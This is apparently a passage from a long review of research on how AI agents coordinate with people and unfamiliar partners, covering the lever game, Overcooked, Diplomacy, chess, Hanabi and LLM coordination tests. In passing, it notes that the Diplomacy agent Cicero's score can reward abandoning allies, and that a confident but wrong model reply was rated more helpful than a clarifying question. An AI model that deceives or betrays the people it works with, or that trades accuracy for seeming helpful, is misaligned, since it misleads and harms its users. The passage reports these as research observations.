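The first step again requires a model of the partner. Whiff has to find out whether Poof is cooperating, and if he can't be sure, he has to estimate the chance that Poof will push. Team reasoning also doesn't choose between equally good plans. The agent and the researcher can correctly conclude that they should split the cleaning and the writing, but still not know who should clean. To settle that, they need a convention, a focal point, or a brief conversation.

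Team reasoning goes beyond what Sufficiency requires, which is only that an agent take the best action given its beliefs about its partner. A defender of the argument could say that team reasoning is just planning for two, and that a competent planner would adopt it. A designer could build an agent that way, but its success would also depend on the person treating the two of them as a team.

### The lever game

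Machine-learning researchers met the same problem in agents that train by self-play. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game for two strangers. Each picks one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. They earn a point if they pick the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers have no distinguishing marks, so the players can expect at most a tenth of a point.

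Now one of the ten levers gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1. The other nine are indistinguishable, so two strangers who each pick one of them match only one time in nine and get about 0.11 on average. If both instead pick the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that differs, they get 0.9 every time.

Self-play leads agents away from this solution. An agent that practises with a copy of itself can settle on any of the 1-point levers and score 1.0 in training, which is better than 0.9. A second agent, trained separately, can settle on a different one. Hu and colleagues found that separately trained agents scored 1.0 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with each other.

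An agent that reasons carefully about its best response may also miss the odd lever. Suppose it thinks its partner will choose the 0.9 lever with probability *q* and otherwise choose among the other nine at random. The 0.9 lever is then worth 0.9*q* and each of the others (1 − *q*)/9, so the odd lever is better once *q* exceeds about 0.11. An agent that expects its partner to pick among all ten levers at random puts *q* at 0.10. The odd lever is then worth 0.09 and any other 0.10, so the agent correctly picks a 1-point lever. Two agents like this will average about 0.11 points. If each had put *q* slightly higher, above 0.11, both would have chosen the odd lever and scored 0.9.

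*Other-play*, the training method that Hu et al. proposed, makes an agent practise with partners that may break ties differently. It uses the game's symmetries, which are relabellings of the options that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two 1-point levers. Let *J*(*π*<sub>1</sub>, *π*<sub>2</sub>) be the average score when the players follow strategies *π*<sub>1</sub> and *π*<sub>2</sub>. Self-play looks for the pair of strategies that maximises *J*(*π*<sub>1</sub>, *π*<sub>2</sub>), while other-play maximises the average of *J*(*π*<sub>1</sub>, *φ*(*π*<sub>2</sub>)) over all the symmetries *φ*, where *φ*(*π*<sub>2</sub>) is the second strategy with its options relabelled. In training, each player sees the game through its own random relabelling, which changes from one episode to the next. "Pull the third lever" then becomes a random choice among the nine 1-point levers and scores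 0.11 on average, while "Pull the odd one" picks the same lever under every relabelling and scores 0.9.

A designer can also build the symmetry into the agent itself. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) notes that if both players consider only strategies that treat interchangeable levers alike, they will both choose the 0.9 lever.

Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses other-play, the other can't do better than to use it too, and that no other such arrangement pays more. The proof assumes that the options carry no meaningful labels, which excludes Schelling's focal points from the start. The designers must also know the game's symmetries, and the partner must be an agent that someone built for meeting strangers. A person at the other lever has had no such training. (How agents trained by self-play do with real people is a matter for experiment.)

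*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein et al., 2021) gives a precise version of the zero-shot coordination problem, called *label-free coordination*, in which designers choose training methods for agents that will face the same game under different labels. The paper shows that other-play isn't always optimal for this problem, because several incompatible strategies can tie for the highest other-play score. For example, suppose two players in a two-round game with two levers happen to pull the same lever in the first round. In the second round, they could both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. Both plans work perfectly however the levers are labelled, but an agent that repeats will fail to coordinate with one that switches.

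Treutlein and his co-authors added a rule to other-play for breaking such ties, and proved that the revised method is optimal for their problem, label-free coordination. But the rule is arbitrary, and it works only if both designers use the same one. Zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid such arbitrary agreements, so they concluded that label-free coordination doesn't fully capture its aims, and they suggested a revised statement of the problem. The original version of other-play also depends on an agreement. Hu and colleagues had asked which learning rule independent designers should agree on, so the designers still have to agree to use other-play, even though they don't have to agree on a lever.

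Shah uses heads-or-tails to make the point that an agent coordinates less well the wider the range of partners it must suit, and Schelling's results let us estimate how much less. An agent that says "heads" succeeds about 86% of the time with people like his respondents and 50% of the time with partners whose habits could be anything. If half its partners are of each kind, it succeeds 68% of the time, and better planning cannot raise that figure unless the agent can tell which kind it is facing. Other-play prepares an agent for every relabelling at once. In the lever game this lowers the score by only a tenth of a point, but in heads-or-tails the two words are interchangeable once their meanings are removed, so other-play can do no better than chance.

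### Whether knowing the conventions is enough

An AI system trained on much of what people have written has learned a great deal about their habits, such as saying "heads" and, in Britain, driving on the left. Perhaps it can simply follow their existing conventions. Hu and colleagues grant the principle, writing that if an agent could accurately predict what a person would do in any situation, coordinating with that person would reduce to learning a best response to the prediction.

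This is the best reply to the examples of Regan and Hu. It grants that shared aims don't settle who does what, but adds that Transfer supplies the missing knowledge. The reply succeeds where there is a well-known convention and the person expects the agent to follow it. But the agent also needs to recognise when there is no convention, and to choose well when two apply at once.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on coordination games. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob tries to guess which it is. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off without losing points, remove the wall and lose 5 points, or end the game and gain 1. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses right, loses 10 if he guesses wrong, and gains half a point if he declines to guess. If Bob is going to guess, signalling is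 worth 20*p* − 10 points on average, where *p* is the chance that he reads the light as Alice means it, while removing the wall guarantees 5. So Alice should signal only if she is more than 75% sure that Bob will understand her. She has no reason to be that sure of a stranger, because the light could mean either animal and they have not agreed on a code.

Models from different companies often signalled anyway, and their average scores fell well below 5. In one game Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that nothing favoured either code, but reasoned that "on" would usually go with "cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural reading was "dog". Newer models varied in how often they removed the wall. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6–11% of trials. Claude Opus 5 never did at its lowest reasoning-effort setting, but did in 74% of trials at its highest. Two much smaller models nearly always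 took the safe option.

Hayler and colleagues then told each model that its partner was an identical copy. If a model consistently finds one code natural, it can safely use that code with a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of trials instead of 75%, as though it had a natural code to rely on. But it then turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information.

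Shared meanings did help in other games. When models wrote programs to play a small card game, programs by different models averaged 9.5 points out of 10 because they independently paired A with 1 and C with 2. Other-play and similar methods ignore such meanings and would have scored 8 by playing safe. In a game of hints about cards, models also matched human players' scores and used the same kinds of inference. These results support the reply, at least where one association is much more natural than the alternatives.

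The models did worse when two sensible rules favored different choices. In one game, one lever was worth 1.01 points, slightly more than the others, and a different lever had a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six of its runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one worth more. Either rule would have worked if both models had used it. An alphabetical rule can fail similarly across languages, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

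A short written rule given to all the models, telling them not to rely on arbitrary conventions, solved the coordination problem in the cat-and-dog game. With the rule, every pairing in a later test of four models scored exactly 5. But the rule lowered scores in a version with ten rounds and new labels. Without it, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, each playing with a copy of itself, had averaged 83 and 96 points out of 100 by building up a code as they played. With it, they kept to the safe option and scored 50. The rule worked because all the models had it, so it was itself a kind of prior agreement.

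All these models played with other models, and many of the games removed the familiar context people rely on. Hayler and colleagues also can't tell whether the models misjudged their partners or failed to notice that they shared no convention. The results are therefore weak evidence about how often an agent would fail with a person, but they do show that a system can know many human conventions and still be wrong about whether one applies.

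Most coordination problems between a person and an AI agent are easy because, in ordinary work, the agent can usually ask. Problems are harder when there is no time to talk, or when neither party notices that there is anything to settle. The archaeology agent, for example, didn't ask what "later" meant because it thought it knew.

A convention also depends on what the person expects of the agent. Suppose an AI assistant in Lewis's Oberlin knows that the original caller rings back after a call is cut off. Its own call is cut off, so it rings back. If the person at the other end doubts that a machine would know the local custom, she may be dialling too, and both will get a busy signal.

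## Evidence from game-playing agents paired with people

The rules of a cooperative game give both players the same goal, a high score, so if a skilled agent still does badly with a person, the cause can't be a misunderstanding about the goal. Games therefore give a fairly direct test of Transfer, the premise that an agent good at finding ways to achieve goals in other domains will also find ways to work with people. Most of the experiments date from before 2025, and their agents learned one game each, usually by self-play. They provide little evidence about today's most capable systems, but they compare solo skill with joint skill more carefully than most later work does.

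### Why self-play is safer in competition

Programs trained by self-play have beaten expert players at Go and StarCraft, although many of their human opponents did things the programs had never encountered in training. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) suggested that competition protects such programs from the effects of unfamiliar human behavior, and that they would lose this protection when cooperating.

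The reason lies in the definition of an equilibrium. Write *u*(*x*, *y*) for the agent's payoff when it follows strategy *x* and the other player follows *y*, and suppose that self-play has found an equilibrium (*x*\*, *y*\*). In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent gains whatever the agent loses, so *y*\* is the reply that makes the agent's payoff as small as possible. Any other reply leaves the agent at least as well off:

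*u*(*x*\*, *y*) ≥ *u*(*x*\*, *y*\*) for every *y*.

If the players share one payoff, *y*\* is instead the reply that makes that payoff as large as possible, and the inequality turns round:

*u*(*x*\*, *y*) ≤ *u*(*x*\*, *y*\*) for every *y*.

The score that the agent reaches in training is therefore the least it can expect in the competitive game and the most it can expect in the cooperative one. Carroll et al. illustrate this with two decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent plays safe and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because its opponent blunders. In the cooperative tree, the agent makes the move that leads to 8 points if its partner plays well, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1.

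The guarantee holds exactly only for an exact equilibrium, which no program finds in a large game. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA that beat top human players in a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy. They then trained another program solely to exploit DORA, and it beat DORA about 90% of the time. The guarantee also doesn't extend to games with three or more players, even when one player's gain is always a loss for the rest.

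### Overcooked

To test cooperation, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, and an episode lasts 400 steps. There were five kitchens:

- *Cramped Room* is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- *Asymmetric Advantages* places one cook better for filling pots and the other better for delivering soup.
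- *Coordination Ring* is a narrow loop, so the cooks have to avoid walking round it in opposite directions.
- *Forced Coordination* separates the cooks so that neither can make and serve a soup alone.
- *Counter Circuit* rewards passing onions across a counter over carrying them round it.

One agent learned by self-play, and another learned in a group of three agents that practised with each other. The researchers compared these with a human-aware agent, which practised with a network trained to imitate people. In most kitchens, it first had a period of self-play. To train the network, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and used half of them. A second network, trained on the other half, stood in for a person during testing.

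The agents that had practised only with other agents scored very well with agents like themselves but far worse with the stand-in. They struggled to match even the agent that simply copied people. Part of the drop was unavoidable, because a clumsy partner limits any team's score. To allow for this, the researchers trained another agent directly with the stand-in. It scored much higher than the self-play agents, and the human-aware agent came closer than those agents to matching it.

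Another of their experiments used planning programs, which resemble the consequentialist agents in the argument more closely. One planner worked out a near-optimal plan for both cooks, took the first step, then planned again based on what its partner had done. It outscored the self-play learners when paired with a copy of itself, but its score fell sharply when it was paired with the stand-in. Much of the loss seemed to occur because the planner assumed its partner would move optimally, when people move much more slowly.

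A planner given the stand-in's exact rule of behaviour did well, but one given the other imitation, made from different games by people in the same kitchen, often got stuck in a loop and scored little or nothing. The loops were partly an artefact, because the planner and the imitations always made the same choice in the same situation, so nothing could break a loop once it began. Limited resources also restricted the test to two kitchens. Still, all the planners were good at planning and differed mainly in what they assumed about their partner, which suggests that planning skill did not make up for a slightly wrong model of the partner.

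The same pattern appeared with real people, but more weakly. Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one of the three learned agents. The human-aware agent scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the other two. Over all kitchens, its advantage was significant against both the self-play agent (*p* = 0.01) and the group-trained one (*p* < 0.01). That analysis left out games in which people seemed to be obstructing the agent to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (*p* = 0.06). In some kitchens, a person with the human-aware agent also outscored two people playing together.

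Carroll and his co-authors think the effect was weaker because people, unlike the stand-in, could adapt to the agent. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent kept to one route to the serving hatch even when someone was in the way, and people learned to keep clear. People adapted less successfully in Asymmetric Advantages, where the self-play agent used only the top pot. It would wait there for the person to deliver a soup while the person was filling the bottom pot.

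Some of what looks like failed coordination in these examples seems to be a failure to handle unfamiliar situations. Practising with an erratic imitation of a person also exposes an agent to more varied situations, and Carroll et al. acknowledged that this alone might explain the benefit, though they thought this unlikely. *OvercookedV2* (2025) gives the explanation more support. It describes games of Cramped Room that its researchers played with the agents Carroll's group had released, including the human-aware one. When people did something unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters, the agents stopped making progress. They stood in corners, or kept picking up the same onion and putting it down. The agents could still carry out every step needed to make another soup, and the kitchen was the simplest of the five. They seem to have stalled because the situation was unfamiliar, so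 the 2019 results partly measure how narrow their skill was.

### Diplomacy

In the full game of Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They write their orders secretly and carry them out at the same time. A unit usually needs another unit's support to take a defended place, and players can support each other's units. A support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so even allies who want the same result have to guess the same plan. Diplomacy is an imperfect test of well-meaning agents because the players are rivals overall, but it does test whether skilled agents also coordinate well.

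Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a version of DORA for the seven-player game, again without human data. They tested programs by having one copy of one program play six copies of another. If the two were equally good, the single copy would average a seventh of the points, or 14.3%. DORA got 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, a program built on records of human games, while SearchBot got 1.1% against six DORAs. DORA had learned to play very well with copies of itself, but its style fitted badly with human-like players. It also fitted badly with other versions of DORA: two that were trained separately scored only 3–8% against each other.

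Another agent used the same learning method but started from human games and kept drawing its candidate moves from a model of human play. It got 36.3% against six SearchBots, more than twice an equal share. Skill can therefore add a great deal once an agent starts from the habits of the people around it. Skill also helped without those habits, as DORA got 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, a weaker program built on human games. The opponents in all these seven-player games were programs, so the figures are indirect evidence about people.

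Starting from human play doesn't ensure that an agent stays close to it. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers took a program that imitated human Diplomacy players and improved it by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error for reward. Cooperation broke down. The remedy was to make the agent pay for departing from human habits. In its simplest form, the agent chooses the probabilities π of its actions to maximise

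expected payoff − λ · KL(π ‖ τ),

where τ gives the probabilities with which people would choose each action, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far π has moved from τ. The best choice gives each action *a* a probability proportional to τ(*a*)·*e*<sup>*u*(*a*)/λ</sup>, where *u*(*a*) is its expected payoff.

Suppose people support one attack 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the agent calculates that the rarer attack is worth 0.1 more. The agent then chooses the rarer attack about 23% of the time with λ at 0.1, and about 94% of the time with λ at 0.02. A high λ thus keeps the agent to what people expect unless it calculates that another move is worth much more. The search can use the same calculation to predict other players' moves, assuming that they too mostly follow habit but notice good opportunities. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy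 via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), this kind of search predicts human moves at least as well as pure imitation does and plays much better.

In 2022 Meta's researchers added conversation to this kind of planning. Their agent Cicero used a language model trained on messages from human games. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it averaged more than twice the score of the human players. It could hardly have done that without people's cooperation. But the score measures what Cicero gained for itself, and a player can do well in Diplomacy by abandoning an ally at the right moment.

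### Strong chess engines with weak partners

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) paired strong chess engines with a much weaker one on the same side. The weak partner was a version of Maia, a program that imitates human players, trained on games by people at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. The standard strong partner was Leela, a superhuman engine trained by self-play. In the "tag team" game, a coin toss before each move decided which partner made it, and the two couldn't consult. The strong engine therefore had to avoid positions that its weak partner couldn't handle.

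The researchers built three engines that took the weak partner into account. The *tree* engine searched ahead using only Maia's judgements of moves and positions. The *expector* looked two moves ahead (one by each side), averaging over the coin tosses and what each possible player would do. The *attuned* engine was a copy of Leela with further training on tag-team games. Each engine played ordinary chess against Leela, then joined Maia in a tag team against Leela and another Maia. Scores are percentages of the available points, so 50 means the sides were equal.

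| Engine | Alone against Leela | With Maia, against Leela and Maia |
|---|---|---|
| Expector | 14.0 | 66.5 |
| Tree | 0.5 | 56.5 |
| Attuned | 12.5 | 55.0 |
| Maia itself | 0.0 | 7.5 |

All three partner-aware engines were far weaker than Leela when playing alone, but they beat it when playing in a team. The tree engine rarely scored against Leela in ordinary chess, yet it was a better teammate. In the expector's games, the expector lost slightly more winning chance per move than Leela did, an average of 1.37 percentage points compared with 1.16. But its Maia partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's Maia partner lost 4.21.

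Strength still mattered in a partner. Maia paired with another Maia could predict its partner well but still lost heavily, because both were too weak to compete with Leela. Above some level of strength, being able to predict the partner helped more than additional strength.

Part of the advantage also came from exploiting the other side's weak player. A version of the expector that looked only one move ahead, and so could set traps but not help its partner, scored 62.5%. A version that planned only to help its partner scored 57.0%, which is a modest gain but the better measure of cooperation.

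The expector's skill with Maia carried over only to similar partners. It was paired with imitations of 23 individual people, but modelled each one only as a generic player of about the same rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it clearly beat Leela's team with 18 of them. It scored 44% and lost when paired with a weakened version of the engine Stockfish, which played as well as Maia but in a very different style. No people took part, and the partners' skill and style stayed fixed.

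### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's hand but not their own. They try to build five piles of cards, one of each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They may tell each other only which cards in a hand share a colour or a number, and the number of hints is limited. Good players therefore make each hint carry extra meaning, much as bridge players do with bids. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would guess.

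When *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed the game as a test for AI, it reported that learners trained separately scored only slightly more than zero together. Later training methods made separately trained agents much more compatible with each other, but not always with people. In 2021, Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected average scores from earlier studies, including these:

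| Agent | With a copy | With other agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play learner | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-play learner | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Hand-written rules | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

The self-play learner had also practised predicting which of its own cards were playable. Other-play prevents agents from settling on arbitrary labels, as in the lever game. Conditions differed between the studies, so small differences in score between them mean little, but the self-play and other-play learners played with people in the same experiment. Hu and colleagues gave both learners the same shuffled decks and had each person play one game with each. The learners scored almost the same when paired with copies of themselves, but their scores with people differed by more than six points. The hand-written agent scored half as much as the self-play learner when each was paired with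 a copy of itself, but it was a much better partner for people. Its rules included a model of what a human player would infer from a hint. Pairs of people on one Hanabi website average 17 points, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021).

Siu and colleagues then had 29 people, many of them experienced, play three games with the other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a hand-written program, without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.71), though a study this small could miss a moderate difference. The players clearly preferred SmartBot. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that people found the other-play agent unpredictable and untrustworthy, and disliked it even when the team scored well.

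A larger study has since changed part of that picture. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play with two agents each, out of a pool of eight. This time people rated SmartBot and the other-play agent about equally as teammates. Some of the highest ratings went to learned agents trained by a method called off-belief learning, which starts from play based only on the facts of the game, without hidden conventions. So hand-written rules are not necessary for a partner that people like. (How such training methods work is a separate topic.)

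An agent's skill with other programs poorly predicted how people rated its teamwork. Among the seven agents left after excluding one that played at random, average score with unrelated programs had almost no correlation with people's teamwork ratings (*r* = 0.05). The correlation was slightly higher for an agent's score with a copy of itself (*r* = 0.17) and for the score that the person and the agent achieved together (*r* = 0.20). These figures are rough because they come from so few agents.

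Players could press a button when they thought the agent's last move was questionable. Of the presses after the agent played a card, 43% followed a move where the agent already had enough information to know the card wouldn't fit. These moves were blunders that had little to do with conventions. Some of what people disliked in these agents was therefore bad play that was rare when the agents played with each other.

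### Capture the flag and Dota

Two well-known systems did well with human teammates despite having trained only with other agents. In 2019, Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind reported on agents that played capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena, where teams of two raid each other's base. The agents trained together as a population on randomly generated maps. In a tournament with 40 people, who served as both teammates and opponents, the agents won more often than strong human players. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

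OpenAI Five, a system that plays the five-a-side game Dota 2, trained in games where copies of itself controlled every character. In 2019, after it beat the reigning world champions, OpenAI let people join its team. It could work with them without further training, and OpenAI reported that people felt supported by it. This evidence is weaker because it came from exhibition games and players' impressions rather than a controlled comparison.

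Both cases support Transfer. The agents had the team's goal, were highly skilled and had never practised with a person, and people were glad to have them on the team. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues acknowledged these successes but suggested that the advantage might come from the agents' individual ability rather than from coordination with their human teammates.

The chess results show that an agent's strength can hide its weaknesses as a partner. If Hamade's team had tested only Leela and Maia as partners for a weak player, Leela's side would have won more than nine points in ten, and a self-play engine would have seemed an excellent partner. Its weaknesses showed only in comparison with engines that took the partner into account. Neither the capture-the-flag tournament nor the Dota games included an agent of similar strength that had learned about people. They show augmentation, since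 people did better with these teammates than with ordinary ones, but they can't show how much better a partner-aware agent would have done.

### Why the games differ

The games also differ in how much a team can achieve when its members' choices don't fit together. In a rough model, the team's result is *a* + *h* + *cm*, where *a* and *h* are what the agent and the person each achieve individually, *m* is how often their choices fit together, and *c* is the value of a good fit. Suppose a superhuman agent replaces a human teammate, raising *a* from 2 to 10 but lowering *m* from 0.9 to 0.5. The team gains 8 points from the agent's skill, but the poorer fit loses it 2 points if *c* is 5 and 12 points if *c* is 30.

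In capture the flag, a fast and accurate player can steal a flag or defend a base while a teammate does something else, so *a* is large. A teammate can also see where the agent is going and join in. In the lever game, both *a* and *h* are zero. Both are close to zero in Hanabi, because players learn about their own cards mainly through each other's hints, and a hint that the two players interpret differently can be worse than no hint. Seven-player Diplomacy falls between capture the flag and Hanabi. A strong player gains something alone, which may be why DORA did well against the weaker DipNet, but a support order is wasted if it doesn't match the supported unit's order.

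The Overcooked results fit this account only in part. The human-aware agent did relatively poorly in Forced Coordination, where no cook can serve a soup alone, although its advantage should have been greatest there if the need to coordinate were all that mattered. It did poorly because the imitation of people it had trained with was inaccurate in that kitchen. A good partner model is more valuable when a task requires coordination, but it is no easier to build.

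Variety in training may matter as much as conventions. The capture-the-flag agents trained on new maps and with different teammates throughout, so a person's odd behaviour was less likely to create a situation unlike any in their training. Carroll's agents each trained in a single kitchen. None of these experiments varied the two factors separately, so how much of the difference each explains is uncertain.

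The results count most against one half of the Transfer premise, that an agent that masters a task will also have a good model of whoever else is doing it. They are less relevant to the other half, that a competent planner will learn what it needs to know about its partner. Carroll's planner recalculated after every step but kept assuming that the person would move perfectly, however often the person didn't. A broadly competent planner would presumably check that assumption. In several of these studies, the people learned to work around the agent. In Cramped Room, they stepped aside when the agent's cook didn't give way. In the 2021 Hanabi experiment, scores rose from the first set of games to the second, which Siu and colleagues attributed to the human players adapting.

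## Training conditions under which cooperation carries over to new partners

The self-play agents that cooperated poorly with people in the game Overcooked had each trained with one kind of partner in one kitchen. Later researchers mostly kept the game but changed the training. Some added less skilled partners or partners with their own preferences, and others added thousands of new kitchens. Their results show what experience an agent needs for its skill with one partner to carry over to another. It is less clear whether a more capable learner would need that experience.

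### Partners who differ in skill

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced a training method called *fictitious co-play*. First, the designers train 32 agents separately by self-play. Each starts from different random settings, so they settle on different habits. The designers keep three versions of each agent: the untrained one, the one that had reached half its final score, and the finished one. In the second stage, a new agent practises with all 96. These partners have stopped learning, so the new agent has to do all the adjusting. It can use its memory of the game so far to work out what sort of partner it has.

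To find out which part of the method mattered, Strouse and colleagues left parts of it out and counted soups delivered per game with unfamiliar partners:

| Unfamiliar partner | Trained with finished partners only | Finished partners with varied networks | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a person | 4.7 | 7.0 | 10.6 |
| Other self-play agents | 6.9 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Agent moving at random | 1.0 | 3.2 | 8.6 |

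Practising with 32 experts who had different habits was not enough. The agent also needed practice with partners who dither and blunder.

The result also held with real people in an online study, where 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained in different ways. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soups, and people preferred it to every alternative, including an agent trained with a model that imitated people. That model learned from only half the data from five recorded games per kitchen, so a better one might have narrowed the gap. People stood still much of the time, which agents trained only with experts had rarely encountered in training. People and the fictitious co-play agent both used the two cooking pots about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

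### Partners who want something else

All the partners in that pool were trained for the game's score, even if some are bad at getting it. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, built a kitchen where this causes trouble. Players can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are much further away. When they ran fictitious co-play there, every partner in the pool learned to cook only onions, and so did the final agent. If its partner started a tomato soup, the agent put onions in the pot and spoiled it.

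Their remedy, *hidden-utility self-play*, adds partners with preferences of their own. The designers list events in the game, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and give each a random weight. They then train a partner to maximise the weighted count, while the agent training beside it is rewarded only for the game's score. They discard partners that behave alike, mix the rest with an equal number of ordinary ones, and train the final agent with the mixture. The final agent is still rewarded only for the game's score, so it helps a partner that prefers tomato soup because that is how to score with that partner. It therefore learns to predict and accommodate its partner's preferences without coming to share them.

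Yu and colleagues first tested the agent with a scripted partner that kept putting tomatoes into pots. The pair averaged 277.9 points, while three agents trained with varied partners that had no hidden preferences averaged between 15.6 and 23.3. The script exaggerated how a person might play, and the differences were smaller in tests with 60 volunteers. In the tomato kitchen, the agent made an average of 1.41 correct additions of tomatoes to a pot that already held some, while the other agents made none. In another kitchen with mixed orders, its teams averaged 383 points, compared with 317 to 324 for the other agents' teams. In two of the three kitchens with only onions, all the agents scored about the same.

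Yu et al. also proved that any fixed way of playing is an equilibrium choice under some hidden reward. The pool could therefore, in principle, include a match for any person who doesn't adapt to the agent. But people do adapt, and the actual pool includes only the preferences that the designers' list of events can express.

### A head start in modelling people

Designers can also train an agent with a model that imitates people, but recorded human games are scarce. The model usually starts from random settings, so it has to learn both the game and how people differ from experts from the same few records. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) started instead with a network that already played nearly optimally after self-play in many kitchens. They adjusted it to fit the records, then trained a final agent to play with it. They assumed only that people play more like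 an expert than like someone moving at random.

Trained on 20 of 40 recorded games, the ordinary imitation never delivered a soup in any of five new kitchens. It had mostly learned to predict waiting, which makes up about 55% of human moves in the game. The imitation with a head start scored much closer to the "person" it copied. Agents trained with it were the best partners in almost all the new kitchens, though sometimes by a slim margin. Agents trained with the ordinary imitation did worse than agents that had practised only with themselves.

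The "person" in this study was a program tuned to human data, and Yang and colleagues say the results still need to be checked with real people. If the results hold, they support a modest version of Transfer. Skill at the task made it much easier to learn a model of the partner, though it did not supply that model by itself.

### New kitchens instead of new partners

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, asked whether variety in the task could replace variety in partners. Suppose *S*(*A*, *B*, *k*) is the team's score when *A* and *B* play in kitchen *k*. Fictitious co-play trains an agent *A* to maximise the average of *S*(*A*, *P*, *k*) over many partners *P*, with *k* fixed. *Cross-environment cooperation* maximises the average of *S*(*A*, *A*, *k*) over many kitchens. The agent's only partner is a copy of itself,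 but the kitchens come from a generator that can produce about 10<sup>17</sup> of them.

Jha and colleagues argue that training in many different kitchens helps an agent cooperate with strangers because it forces the agent to learn more than a fixed routine. In a single kitchen, two copies of an agent can succeed with a routine such as going to the third square from the left and pressing a button. That routine fails when the room changes, so the agent has to learn what the steps of cooking are for and how to keep out of the other cook's way.

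Researchers tested the agents with new partners in 100 new kitchens. Agents trained by fictitious co-play scored zero in all of them, as did agents trained by E3T, a strong rival method in which the practice partner makes some random moves and the agent learns to predict the partner's actions. Learning to work with many partners in one kitchen had not taught these agents to cook in another. The cross-environment agents coped with both the new partners and the new kitchens.

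Eighty people then played in two of the original kitchens, where the fictitious co-play and E3T agents had trained but the cross-environment agents had not. The cross-environment agents still scored significantly higher than fictitious co-play, but lower than E3T. People nevertheless rated the cross-environment agents as better partners and collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that gives way to people will score lower when those people play badly. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Further training in one kitchen improved the agents there but made them worse in new ones.

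A designer can also choose the kitchens instead of drawing them at random. In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025), an agent trained with earlier versions of itself and replayed the combinations of kitchen and partner in which the team scored lowest. This agent beat three rivals in all five unseen kitchens when paired with the simulated person from Yang's study. With 20 students, it beat them in every kitchen except the hardest, where players have to navigate narrow passages. A low score can result from poor coordination or just from an awkward kitchen, and You et al. acknowledge that their method may pick cases too hard to learn from.

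### Whole conversations instead of single replies

Developers commonly train language models by rewarding each reply on its own. This discourages questions, because a question leaves the task unfinished. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated user who asks for code to split a text file into words. An ordinary model wrote the code without asking any questions, and also put everything in lower case and removed common words. The user objected, but the final version was still wrong. A model trained with the paper's method asked first and got it right. However, the ordinary model's confident, wrong first reply received a higher helpfulness rating than the other model's question.

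Their method scores a reply by what happens afterwards. For each candidate reply, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The method scores each continuation as

task success − min(*λN*, 1) + *E*,

where *N* is the amount of text, *λ* sets the penalty for length, and *E* is another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. The reply's reward is the average over continuations. A question scores well if the answer to it improves the result soon enough.

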